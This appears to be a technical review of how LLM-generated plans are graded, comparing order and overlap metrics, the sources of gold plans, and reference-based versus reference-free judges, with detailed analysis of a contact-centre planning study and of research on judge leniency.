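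The **longest common subsequence** is the longest series of gold steps that appears in the plan in the same order, with gaps allowed. It doesn't penalise extra steps, but it gives the same 75% to the harmless swap, the missing step and the plan that compares the scores before fetching them. *HELP* (2025), on household tasks, also reports the longest unbroken run of shared steps, which penalises interruptions and would give the harmless swap 25%.

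**Kendall's τ** measures how many pairs of matched steps are in the same order in both plans. It ranges from −1 to 1, which the table rescales to 0 to 100%. Omissions don't affect it, so it needs to be combined with a score for content. Pourasghari and colleagues give order 30% of the total and content the rest. When they tested this by shuffling the steps of 233 gold plans, the average order score fell from 1.00 to 0.53. At a weight of 30%, that lowers the total by only about 0.14, so a shuffled plan can still score well even if nobody could carry it out.

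**Dependency edges.** An edge is an arrow in the dependency graph. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) checks, for each gold edge, whether the plan contains both steps in the right order. The harmless swap no longer lowers the score. A missing step lowers it more if many edges touch that step, which is often reasonable, since other steps depend on it. The paper also reports an all-or-nothing version that requires every edge to be right.

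When a planner splits steps, two steps joined directly in the gold plan may be connected only through extra steps in the generated one. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, count a gold edge as recovered if any path connects the two matching steps. They grade graphs of reasoning steps, but the rule also applies to plans. However, a planner can recover every gold edge by putting all the steps in a single line, in any workable order, even though the plan then forbids steps from running in parallel. Scoring edges for precision too would catch this.

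*Raven* (2026), which grades plans for teams of specialist agents, avoids the problem of splitting by merging all of each specialist's steps into one. The planner can then divide a research task into any number of steps without penalty. But it can also leave out a research step without penalty, as long as another one remains and the links between specialists don't change.

The choice of order score can greatly change the result on real plans. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) applies three order scores to the same laboratory protocols. GPT-4o's protocols scored 73 out of 100 on the longest common subsequence, 70 on Kendall's τ, and 24 on a strict score. The strict score gives credit only if the two sequences are identical or one contains all the steps of the other in order. The paper's reason for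 this rule is that a protocol in the wrong order is useless in the lab. But the strict score also gives zero to A B X D when the gold plan is A B C D, even though the shared steps are in order, so a score of 24 doesn't mean that three quarters of the protocols were out of order.

If the dependencies between steps are known, a score based on edges best measures whether the steps are in the correct order. The other scores need only a list of steps, which is probably why they are still common.

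### Where gold plans come from

Some gold plans are records of people doing the task. Shahnovsky and Dror carried out 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks and left out 18 because they weren't sure how to do them. A record like this usually shows one way that works, but it can contain mistakes. In the map example, the person selects travel on foot and, in the steps as printed, never switches back to driving for the second leg. A judge that computes precision would mark down a plan that correctly switched back.

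*Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026) extracts gold plans from real service dialogues. Its judge first checks whether the generated plan starts with the same decision as the gold plan, to reply or to call a tool, and then compares the details. This method treats whatever happened in the dialogue as correct, even when asking the customer a question and looking up the answer would both have been reasonable.

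People also write gold plans without carrying them out. Pourasghari and colleagues had 19 contributors photograph rooms and write instructions and plans for them, and a small team then corrected the results. Nobody independently annotated the tasks a second time, so we don't know how often two people would have written the same plan. The laboratory protocols come from published collections, and the researchers cleaned and processed them, reducing their number from about 23,000 to 12,000.

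Aghzal and colleagues made their gold plans from the web pages and actions that experts had already marked as required for each task. They used gpt-5-nano to turn these into readable steps, then corrected steps that were incomplete, too specific or badly phrased. For example, they changed "Decide whether you are searching for the PlayStation 5 digital edition" to an instruction to search for it. The content is fairly reliable because it comes from the experts' marks, but the matching scores are sensitive to the level of detail, which comes partly from the model and the researchers.

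Symbolic planners, programs that search for a valid sequence of actions in a PDDL problem, offer the strongest guarantee because their plans are valid by construction, and some can prove that a plan is optimal. They can also list several valid plans, which people rarely have time to do.

### Choosing among several gold plans

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, make use of this. They revised the study in 2026 to include newer models, and the details below come from the revised version. Comparing with a single gold plan seemed too strict to them, so they have a planner called SymK produce the five lowest-cost plans for each problem. A program then picks the one most similar to the plan under test, with no language model involved. The similarity score for each candidate is

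S = ⅔ × (longest unbroken run of shared actions) + ⅓ × (longest common subsequence) − length penalty

The penalty grows with the difference in length and is twice as heavy when the plan under test is the shorter one.

One example has three blocks. Block c sits on a, block b is on the table, and the goal is to have b on c. The shortest plan has two actions: pick up b and stack it on c. Gemma 4 26B instead proposed picking up c, stacking c on a, stacking b on c and stacking a on b. This plan fails at the first action because "pick up" works only for blocks on the table, and c is on a.

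The two-action plan shares one action with Gemma's and gets S = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another candidate, with four actions, lifts c off a, puts it back, and then follows the two-action plan. It is as long as Gemma's plan and shares two nonconsecutive actions with it, so it gets S = ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 = 1.33, and the program picks it.

The judge grades Gemma's plan against the most similar gold plan. An action gets 1 if it is identical to the gold action in the same position, 0.5 if it is identical to one in another position, and less for a partial resemblance. Gemma's plan averages 0.47 against the chosen gold plan, but would average about 0.19 against the two-action plan. Much of the difference comes from "stack c on a", which gets full marks because the chosen gold plan includes the same pointless detour. Choosing the most similar gold plan avoids penalizing valid alternatives, but it can also raise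 a bad plan's score for resembling a wasteful one.

Armony and colleagues limit this risk by also running the validator VAL. If a plan is valid, its main score depends only on how much longer it is than the optimal plan. Resemblance to the gold plan affects the main score only for invalid plans. They got largely comparable results when they repeated the analysis with the optimal plan as the only reference. The choice of reference can therefore change one plan's score a lot but have little effect on averages over thousands of plans.

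When plans are written in ordinary language, no planner can list the alternatives, so someone has to write each one. Shahnovsky and Dror, Aghzal and colleagues, and Pourasghari and colleagues all use a single gold plan per task. Pourasghari and colleagues warn that their score therefore measures agreement with one reference rather than quality. In one of their lowest-scoring cases, with a score close to zero, the planner had chosen a plausible object in the photograph, but not the one in the gold plan.

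## Which qualities of a plan does a gold plan help a judge to see?

A gold plan helps a judge most with questions that require local knowledge, such as which of a company's tools can supply a particular fact. It helps very little with things the judge can check in the plan itself, such as format. The main evidence is a February 2026 contact-centre study by Nathan and colleagues, who had the same judge grade the same plans with and without a gold plan, one criterion at a time, and compared the results with human rankings. The direction of their result is believable, but the size of the gains is less certain because the test favoured the judge that saw the gold plan.

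The work comes from Observe.AI, which makes contact-centre software. In June 2026 the company announced in *Observe.AI at ACL 2026* that ACL, a leading language-processing conference, had accepted the paper.

### The gold plans and the seven criteria

GPT-4o wrote the study's 600 questions in the style of the company's customers. The team used 20 of them as examples in prompts, 80 to validate the judges and 500 to test 14 planners.

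Each gold plan started as a draft by Nova-Lite, a small Amazon model. GPT-4o went through the draft step by step and tagged faults, such as a wrong tool or a step that covers too much at once. A second GPT-4o prompt then edited the plan. This tagging and editing repeated until a full pass changed nothing, or for at most four passes, and people reviewed the final version. For the first 100 questions, including the 80 for validation, people did the tagging and editing. Nobody ran the plans at this stage, so a plan that reads well but returns an empty table could still become a gold plan.

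The team kept every distinct version of the plan for each question, 5.5 on average. One question was what customers are most unhappy about in refund-related calls longer than 30 minutes. The draft plan was to fetch the relevant interactions from the database, then ask the transcript tool what customers were unhappy about. The gold plan also puts that question to the database, which records the reasons for calls, and adds a step to combine the two answers. It also replaces "interactions" with "calls", since interactions include chats and emails. An outsider could read the draft closely and find nothing wrong with it.

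The judge grades plans on seven criteria, worth 100 points in total:

| Criterion | Points | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | Each step asks its tool for something the tool can do |
| Format | 20 | Software can parse the plan, and steps refer correctly to earlier results |
| Step executability | 15 | Each step is simple enough for a single tool call |
| Query adherence | 15 | The plan would fully answer the question if every step worked |
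| Dependencies | 10 | Each step lists the earlier steps it needs, and no others |
| Redundancy | 10 | Database steps don't repeat filters, and every step contributes to the answer |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | The plan asks both the database and the transcripts where both are useful |

The judge gives zero, half or full marks for query adherence. For each of the other six criteria, the score is the share of steps that pass. The team split the weight 70 to 30 between the first four criteria and the last three, then chose weights within that split that made the total score rise along the edit histories. On this scale, the refund draft scored 79.5 and the gold plan scored 100.

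### What the gold plan added

For each of the 80 validation questions, annotators ranked the last three versions of the plan on every criterion. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the same three plans, and the team counted how often its scores put them in the same order as the people had. They tried one prompt for all seven criteria and a separate prompt for each, both with and without the gold plan. The table gives the percentage of orderings that matched:

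| Criterion | One prompt, no gold plan | One prompt, gold plan | Separate prompts, no gold plan | Separate prompts, gold plan | Gain with separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 39 | 54 | 93 | 94 | +0.6 |
| Dependencies | 63 | 68 | 96 | 97 | +1.3 |
| Redundancy | 53 | 56 | 86 | 89 | +3.2 |
| Step executability | 58 | 60 | 73 | 79 | +6.9 |
| Query adherence | 40 | 48 | 76 | 85 | +9.6 |
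| Tool-prompt alignment | 49 | 53 | 65 | 81 | +15.9 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 12 | 43 | 60 | 94 | +34.0 |
| Average | 45 | 54 | 78 | 89 | +10.2 |

With separate prompts, the judge already agreed with people more than 90% of the time on format and dependencies, so a gold plan could barely help there. But room for improvement doesn't fully explain the differences in gains. Agreement on step executability rose by 7 of a possible 27 points, while agreement on tool-prompt alignment rose by 16 of a possible 35.

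A better explanation is that some criteria require the judge to know more than others. To grade tool-prompt alignment, it needs to know what the database holds, and the tool descriptions in its prompt evidently don't include enough of this. The gold plan shows which tool the annotators chose for nearly the same request. Step executability also depends on how the tools behave, but the team supplied that knowledge in the prompt with a rule that a database step requesting more than three things is too complex. That may be why the gold plan added less for this criterion.

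The published prompts for format, dependencies and redundancy include only the generated plan, although Nathan and colleagues describe all seven criteria as reference-based. If the judge saw no gold plan for these three criteria, their gains of 1 to 3 points roughly measure how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the gold plan. The gains on the other four criteria are all larger.

The 34-point gain on tool-usage completeness mostly follows from how the criterion is defined. The judge has to look in the gold plan for two steps that ask different tools the same question. The generated plan loses a mark if it includes only one of the two, and gets full marks if the gold plan has no such pair. Without the gold plan, the judge has to guess where the annotators wanted both tools. We could have predicted without an experiment that a judge needs the reference when the reference defines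 the criterion. Leaving this criterion out lowers the average gain from 10 points to 6.

Under this rule, a plan that includes neither of the two steps also loses no points, so a planner can score well with plans that don't address the task. That is probably why Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest of the 14 planners overall, had the highest average on this criterion, 8.84 out of 10.

### Did the test favour the gold plan?

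The gold plan was one of the three plans in every ranking. A judge given the gold plan can recognise the copy and give it full marks without assessing it. The judge would then agree with the annotators on two of the three pairwise comparisons in each set, as long as they also ranked the gold plan at least level with the others. It would have been fairer to rank only earlier versions, or plans by other planners.

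Recognition probably inflated the gains, but it can't easily explain why they differ so much. If the judge had only favoured the familiar plan, step executability should have gained about as much as tool-prompt alignment.

Ties are another weakness, because the team counted them as agreement. By their description, a judge that gave all three plans the same score would never be wrong. This inflates the judge's agreement on criteria where the versions hardly differ. In the refund example, the first draft and the gold plan both got full marks for format, dependencies and redundancy, so the judge had no difference to detect. The 12% for tool-usage completeness, with one prompt and no gold plan, also looks remarkably bad under this rule. The judge must often have ranked the plans in the opposite order to the annotators, since equal scores would have counted as agreement.

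The 80 questions weren't fully held out either. Nathan and colleagues call them held out in one place but elsewhere list them as data for tuning the judges, and they also used them to choose the weights. Tuning would raise agreement in general, but it would exaggerate the benefit of the gold plan only if the team spent more effort on the reference-based prompts. That is possible, since they adopted those prompts.

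The human rankings look reliable. Two in-house annotators labelled each plan on each criterion, 1,680 labels in all, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The annotators gave the same label 90.9% of the time (κ = 0.82). These figures cover all seven criteria together, so we don't know whether people also find tool-prompt alignment harder than format.

Agreement was lower on the team's other tasks. Weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.74 for overall similarity to the gold plan, 0.70 for the gold plans themselves and 0.66 for the edited revisions. Ordinary κ was 0.68 for the tags on individual steps. The team used its language-model judge to measure how similar two annotators' plans were, so the values for gold plans and revisions depend partly on that judge. Still, the 0.70 suggests that two trained people often wrote different "best" plans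 for the same question.

Only Claude Sonnet 4 was tested both with and without a gold plan. GPT-5 was tested only with gold plans, using separate prompts. It matched 87% of the human orderings on average, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 89%. On step executability, however, the choice of judge mattered more than the reference, since GPT-5 with a gold plan matched only 66%, less than Claude Sonnet 4 did without one.

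This fits a broader result. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) varied the prompt, rating scale, reasoning effort and model across ten judges, and the model had the largest effect. In one task, the judges checked answers against verified ones. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

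Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer judges may need less help with general questions such as whether a step is too complex. They would still need to be given information about what Observe.AI keeps in its database.

### One prompt or seven

In the same experiment, the gold plan mattered less than the number of prompts. Giving each criterion its own prompt raised agreement by 34 points on average, both with and without a gold plan. Adding the gold plan raised it by about 10 points. A judge with seven prompts and no gold plan reached 78% agreement, compared with 54% for a judge with a gold plan and a single prompt.

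One likely cause is interference between criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists. The judge, Qwen3-32B, graded each conversation twice, once with a separate call for every checklist item and once with all items together. The two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of individual items, but agreed on every item in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same method agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show which set of verdicts is right, but *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, offers evidence on accuracy. GPT-4o did worse on every measure when all the criteria were in one prompt.

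A gain of 34 points is probably not typical, though. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 5,003 items with human labels, mainly to compare the judges with cheaper models that work like classifiers. Their conclusions were the same whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. A 34-point drop in accuracy would almost certainly have changed those conclusions.

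Newer models may cope better with long rubrics. Another difference is that Rao and Callison-Burch used the same wording for each criterion in both modes. The contact-centre team wrote a specialised prompt for each criterion, with detailed rules and worked examples, but says only that the combined prompt defined all seven. Some of the 34 points may therefore come from better instructions. None of the other three studies graded plans, so a developer who wants to know how much separate prompts help would have to test it. The test takes little work and doesn't require more gold plans.

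### Two scores from the same gold plan

Nathan and colleagues also built a second reference-based judge, the one-shot evaluator, which grades a plan by its overlap with the gold plan, measured by F1. Two steps match only if they have the same intent, tool, format and dependencies, and a step that combines two gold steps counts as wrong. The F1 score then determines one of seven tiers:

| Tier | F1 |
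|---|---|
| Extremely Good | Above 95% |
| Very Good | Above 85% |
| Good | Above 75% |
| Acceptable | Above 60% |
| Bad | Above 45% |
| Very Bad | Above 30% |
| Extremely Bad | 30% or less, or software can't parse the plan |

On the 80 validation questions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same tier as the annotators for 73 plans and GPT-5 for 72. The team picked Claude Sonnet 4 as its main judge partly because of this one-plan difference. The annotators used the same gold plans and thresholds as the judge, so the high agreement shows that the judge can follow the procedure, but not that overlap measures quality.

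The judge doesn't always follow the procedure, either. The refund draft has two steps and the gold plan has four. Even if both steps match, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%, which is "Acceptable", but the judge gave the draft 81.5, or "Good". One possible reason is that the published prompt defines F1 with the same words as recall, which leaves it unclear what the final score should be.

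The two reference-based scores rank the planners very differently. These are some of the results when the planners saw ordinary example plans in their prompts, without edit histories:

| Planner | Plans in the top two tiers | Rank | Criteria score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49.75% | 1 | 74.06 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 41.12% | 2 | 82.82 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.98% | 3 | 82.78 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.95% | 5 | 77.98 | 9 |
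| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.80% | 7= | 83.33 | 1 |
| Nova-Micro | 15.74% | 11 | 82.07 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00% | 14 | 56.79 | 14 |

Over all 14 planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.44. It rises to 0.73 without o3-mini, so a single planner causes much of the disagreement. When the planners saw edit histories in their prompts, the correlation over all 14 was 0.55. (The histories had no consistent effect on the plans. The share in the top two tiers rose for six planners, fell for five and stayed the same for three.)

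o3-mini ranks low on the criteria score mainly because of format. It trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 9.3 points, of which format accounts for 5.1 and tool-usage completeness, with its strange rule, for 2.2. It did well on the substance of its plans, with the second-highest score for query adherence and the highest for redundancy. The overlap judge is also supposed to reject steps with the wrong format, but o3-mini could hardly have come first on overlap if the judge had done so consistently. A developer whose software can repair format errors would have good reason to prefer o3-mini, but one who runs plans exactly as written might not.

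Claude 3.7 Sonnet's position is less informative because the top eight planners on the criteria score are within 2.3 points of one another, so small changes could reorder them. Different weights wouldn't give o3-mini a high rank, however. It comes eleventh if all seven criteria count equally.

The overlap score might favour planners that write like GPT-4o, which edited the gold plans in the loop. OpenAI models take the first three places on overlap. But they may simply be better planners, and human reviewers seem to have changed the gold plans a great deal. When the team ran the loop on Nova-Lite's plans for the test questions, only 23% of the results reached the top two tiers and about half were "Bad" or worse. If the reviewers had made only minor fixes, as the team says, the loop's plans should have been much closer to the gold plans.

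The choice of judge affects the rankings almost as much as the choice of score. GPT-5 regraded plans for 50 questions from each of the 14 planners. The rank correlation with Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.60 for the criteria score and 0.52 for overlap. By criterion, it ranged from 0.84 for dependencies to 0.35 for tool-usage completeness, which applies to few questions. Nathan and colleagues call the overall agreement strong, but 0.60 leaves room for large changes in the order. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't seem to have favoured its own plans, since both it and GPT-5 ranked them in the middle.

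The reported numbers also don't fit a test set of 500 questions. Every share of plans would then be a multiple of 0.2%, but one is reported as 49.75%. The overlap shares fit 197 plans per planner instead.

The team's results on a public set of 100 test questions can't count as a replication of the main findings, though the team presents their similar pattern as support. Nearly every planner's row is its row from the main results multiplied by a constant, which separate measurements wouldn't produce. For example, GPT-4o's overlap shares are all about 2.5% higher, and o3-mini's scores on the seven criteria are all about 3% higher.

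### Do better plans lead to better answers?

In their last experiment, the team ran three systems on questions written by a language model. The first was the company's existing product, which answers without an explicit plan. The second carried out the human-checked gold plans, and the third ran the same software with plans written by a language model. All three used the same database and transcript tools. For each question, a judge model chose the best of the three answers, with ties allowed.

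The gold plans won or tied for best on 58.7% of questions, the product without a plan on 42.75%, and the model-written plans on only 33.33%. So on this test, model-written plans did worse than no plan. Nathan and colleagues give the number of questions as 200, but the percentages fit 138. On that basis, we can reconstruct the direct comparisons:

| Comparison | First was among the best, second wasn't | Second was among the best, first wasn't |
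|---|---|---|
| Gold plans v model-written plans | 58 | 23 |
| Gold plans v no plan | 66 | 44 |
| No plan v model-written plans | 49 | 36 |

The first comparison is the most convincing, because the software was the same and only the plans differed. It is good evidence that the gold plans contain something useful that the model-written plans lacked. The last comparison is much weaker, because a gap of 49 to 36 could easily be due to chance, and the existing product may differ from the other two systems in ways besides lacking a plan.

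The answers' judge also had no true values against which to check counts, percentages and averages, so the team told it not to focus on whether they were correct. It compared answers on how completely they addressed the question and how little irrelevant material they contained. A plan could therefore win with an answer that did well on both but had the wrong numbers. On 80 held-out questions, the judge's choices matched the final human decisions 80% of the time (κ = 0.65), but this agreement doesn't show that the numbers were right.

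The order reversed on real customers' questions, which had no gold plans. Model-written plans won or tied on 66% of them, and the product without a plan won or tied on 51%. The team reports 100 questions, but the percentages fit a total of 53. In that case, the model-written plans won outright 23 times and the product 15 times, a difference that could also be chance.

The team sees these results as support for its plan scores, since the gold plans scored higher than the model-written ones and led to better answers. But a gold plan is bound to score well when the judge compares it with itself. A better test would give each model-written plan both an overlap score and a criteria score, and check which score better predicts the quality of the plan's answer. That would also help settle whether o3-mini is the best of these planners or nearly the worst.

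## Why do the two kinds of judge give opposite verdicts on the same plan?

The two kinds of judge tend to make opposite mistakes. A reference-based judge can mark down a good plan for differing from the gold plan, while a reference-free judge can pass a bad plan because nothing it reads shows what the plan is missing. The two judges may therefore disagree about whether a good but unusual plan is better than a bad but familiar one.

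### An example of a reversal

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that the blender in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for a refund. Before paying, the shop has to check for a chargeback, which happens when a customer disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the shop. If the shop then sends a refund as well, the customer gets paid twice. Here are an invented gold plan and two candidates:

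| Step | Gold plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the order | Fetch the order | Fetch the order |
| 2 | Check the payment for a chargeback | Submit the order to the claims tool | Summarise the complaint |
| 3 | Refund the card | Read the claims tool's decision | Refund the card |
| 4 | Mark the order as refunded | Email the customer | Mark the order as refunded |
| 5 | Email the customer | – | Email the customer |

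Plan A is a valid alternative because the claims tool checks for a chargeback itself, pays the refund if there isn't one, and updates the order. Plan B copies four of the gold steps but never checks for a chargeback.

With step matching, only the first and last steps of plan A match steps in the gold plan, so plan A has an F1 of 44%. Plan B has four matches and an F1 of 80%. On Nathan and colleagues' scale, plan A is "Very Bad" and plan B is "Good".

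Suppose the tool list describes the claims tool only as settling claims for damaged goods. On the 0-to-3 scale that Oota and colleagues use, a reference-free judge would probably give plan A a 3, since it looks feasible and has nothing unnecessary. Plan B would score 2, because nobody needs the summary.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reference-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50% | 40% | 44% | 3 |
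| Plan B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2 |

The reference-free judge ranks the plans correctly, but only by luck. It takes a point off plan B for a harmless summary and misses the double payment. If the planner deleted the summary, plan B would also score 3, and its F1 would rise to 89%. F1 barely reflects the problem either, because the missing check counts as one step in five.

The two kinds of judge give opposite verdicts on the same plan for four reasons. The plan may be a valid alternative to the gold plan, it may have a flaw that takes domain knowledge to notice, a judge may give high grades by default to plans without an obvious fault, or the gold plan itself may contain an error. Few studies have compared the two kinds of judge on plans, so most of the evidence comes from judging answers, single tool calls and executed episodes.

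### Valid alternatives

Plan A loses marks because the gold plan is only one of several that would work. The contact-centre annotators differed on the "best" plan, which suggests that real gold plans have this problem too.

The closest direct comparison concerns tool calls. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested voice assistants on 313 customer conversations that each called for a tool. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded three assistants' replies with and without seeing the gold tool call. All three scored higher when the judges didn't see it. For two of the three, the difference was statistically significant with both judges.

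In one conversation, the user asked about the capital of Jamaica. The gold answer was a call to a search tool, but the assistant replied directly that the capital is Kingston and described the city. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both failed this reply when they saw the gold call and passed it when they didn't. In another conversation, the user wanted a hotel in Portland. The gold answer was an immediate search, but the assistant first asked about dates and preferences, so both judges failed the reply when they saw the reference. Without the reference, Gemini passed it and GPT-5 still failed it. The study's human annotators preferred Gemini's verdict.

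Laskar and colleagues suggest that judges who see the gold call penalise minor departures from it. That explanation fits the Portland reply better than the Kingston one. The reference-free prompt accepts a reply without a tool call only if no tool is relevant. A search tool presumably was relevant to the Kingston request, so the judges may just have been lenient. People in this study compared the two judges but not the two settings, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from fairness to alternatives and how much from leniency.

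The ranking of the assistants stayed broadly the same, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live first, Qwen3-Omni second and GPT-Realtime-1.5 third. That reassures a developer who only wants to pick the best model, although a ranking of three has little room to change. It is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether a particular reply is acceptable.

A reference answer seems to help a judge most when only one answer is right. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good items and on bad items) was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with no reference or other background knowledge. Part of that gain is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors. That increase was significant under only one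 of two scoring methods, so the evidence of harm is weak.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a larger effect. With a reference answer, a small judge called Kev-4B was right 88% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers, but only 28% of the time on tests of precise instruction-following. With a checklist, it was right 50% of the time on those tests.

But references can help with open-ended requests too. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two answers in five sets of comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4o wrote the references.

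| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing baseline | None | 72.3% |
| Existing prompt | The judge's own answer | 73.3% |
| The same prompt | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| The team's prompt | None | 73.7% |
| The team's prompt, with detailed instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

On average, two judges agreed 81.4% of the time with the team's reference-based prompt and 76.6% of the time with the reference-free baseline. The higher agreement is encouraging, but judges given the same reference can also repeat its mistakes.

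References may have helped here because the judges compared two answers. If using a reference puts both answers at an equal disadvantage, the better one can still win. When a judge grades one plan at a time, the same disadvantage can lower that plan's grade. The instructions also told judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which would be a bad rule for plans because an extra step may be a useful precaution.

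The weaker judges generally gained the most from a reference. With the team's own prompts, it raised Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 63.7% to 73.2%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. This suggests that the reference mainly supplies knowledge or skill that the weaker models lack.

### Flaws that take domain knowledge to notice

A judge that wouldn't have thought to check for a chargeback is unlikely to notice that plan B omits the check. In *No Free Labels* (March 2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found this kind of blind spot in the grading of answers. The results here come from the April 2026 revision.

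Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and people graded the 1,200 answers. Five of those models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

The team also recorded whether each judge model had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows how well the judges agreed with people (Cohen's κ) when they had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

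| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
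| | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer. A human reference made an even larger difference when GPT-4o graded answers one at a time, raising its κ on questions it couldn't answer from 0.16 to 0.81.

The human graders saw the same references, which gives the judges that used them an advantage. This matters less here than it would for plans, because the team designed the finance questions to have unambiguous answers. The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. In a separate comparison, limited to questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ averaged 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with human-verified GPT-4o references, and 0.46 without a reference.

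These judges are old, and current models could answer many more of the questions, but small models still have the problem. In November 2026, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* tested judges on numerical answers about solar cells. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right 85% of the time with the answer key. Without the key, neither Qwen3-8B nor a 14-billion-parameter model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

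Even a very capable judge of plans may lack local facts, as in the contact-centre study. A judge could use general knowledge to suggest a chargeback check, but not to determine whether this shop's claims tool already does one.

### References that the judge writes itself

If no gold plan exists, a developer could ask the judge to write one first and then grade against it. Krumdick and colleagues found that, in paired comparisons, a self-written reference helped every judge on questions it could answer, perhaps because the judge had to work out a solution before reading anyone else's. On questions the judge couldn't answer, the reference made no difference to Phi-4 and lowered agreement for the other four judges. Results were more mixed when judges graded single answers.

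Writing their own references also doesn't stop judges from favouring their own models. The judges passed wrong answers from their own models more often than wrong answers from other models, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or used one they had written.

In Shi and colleagues' comparison, self-written references raised the existing baseline's accuracy by only one point. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's references raised it by less than one point more, so the prompt may have limited both.

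Another problem is that a self-written reference can be too narrow. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives examples from questions about images. A judge that wrote its reference before considering the candidate answers often treated correct details as errors because the reference didn't mention them. The paper proposes building the reference from the candidates instead, by going through every detail in them and keeping, correcting or removing it. This is fairer to thorough answers, although a judge that misses a candidate's mistake may copy it into the reference.

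None of these experiments used plans. In the blender example, a judge with no knowledge of chargebacks would probably write a plan without the check. Plan B would then match that reference almost perfectly.

### Generous defaults

A judge that finds no fault in a plan usually gives it a high grade. Sometimes the prompt requires this, as in Verma and colleagues' study of tool calls, but judges are often lenient without such an instruction.

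Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges on answers in three languages in July 2026. Without a reference, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, but that maximum doesn't show how large the effect usually is. The new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human judgments, which suggests that most of the changes were corrections.

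*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measured the same imbalance in 14 models that judged feedback on faulty computer programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

### The forbidden writes in tau2-bench

The most detailed evidence about leniency comes from executed episodes in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). The paper used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change a company's database. A policy document sets out what the agent may do, and in many tasks the agent should refuse the request. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 90 tasks under four conditions, three times per condition, for 2,160 episodes in total.

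Im graded every episode in four ways:

- **Native scoring:** the benchmark's program compares the final database and the required actions with a gold answer.
- **Judge:** GPT-4.1 mini reads the conversation and the tool calls, without the gold answer or the policy.
- **Judge with policy:** the same model also reads the policy document.
- **Boundary evaluator:** a simple rule compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the gold answer called for a change.

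When the judge graded an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all episodes. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time, so this one did barely better, with a κ of only about 0.07. Its self-agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two random verdicts from a judge this lenient would match about 90% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found two judges in commercial use whose verdicts were highly repeatable but strongly influenced by the order of the answers.

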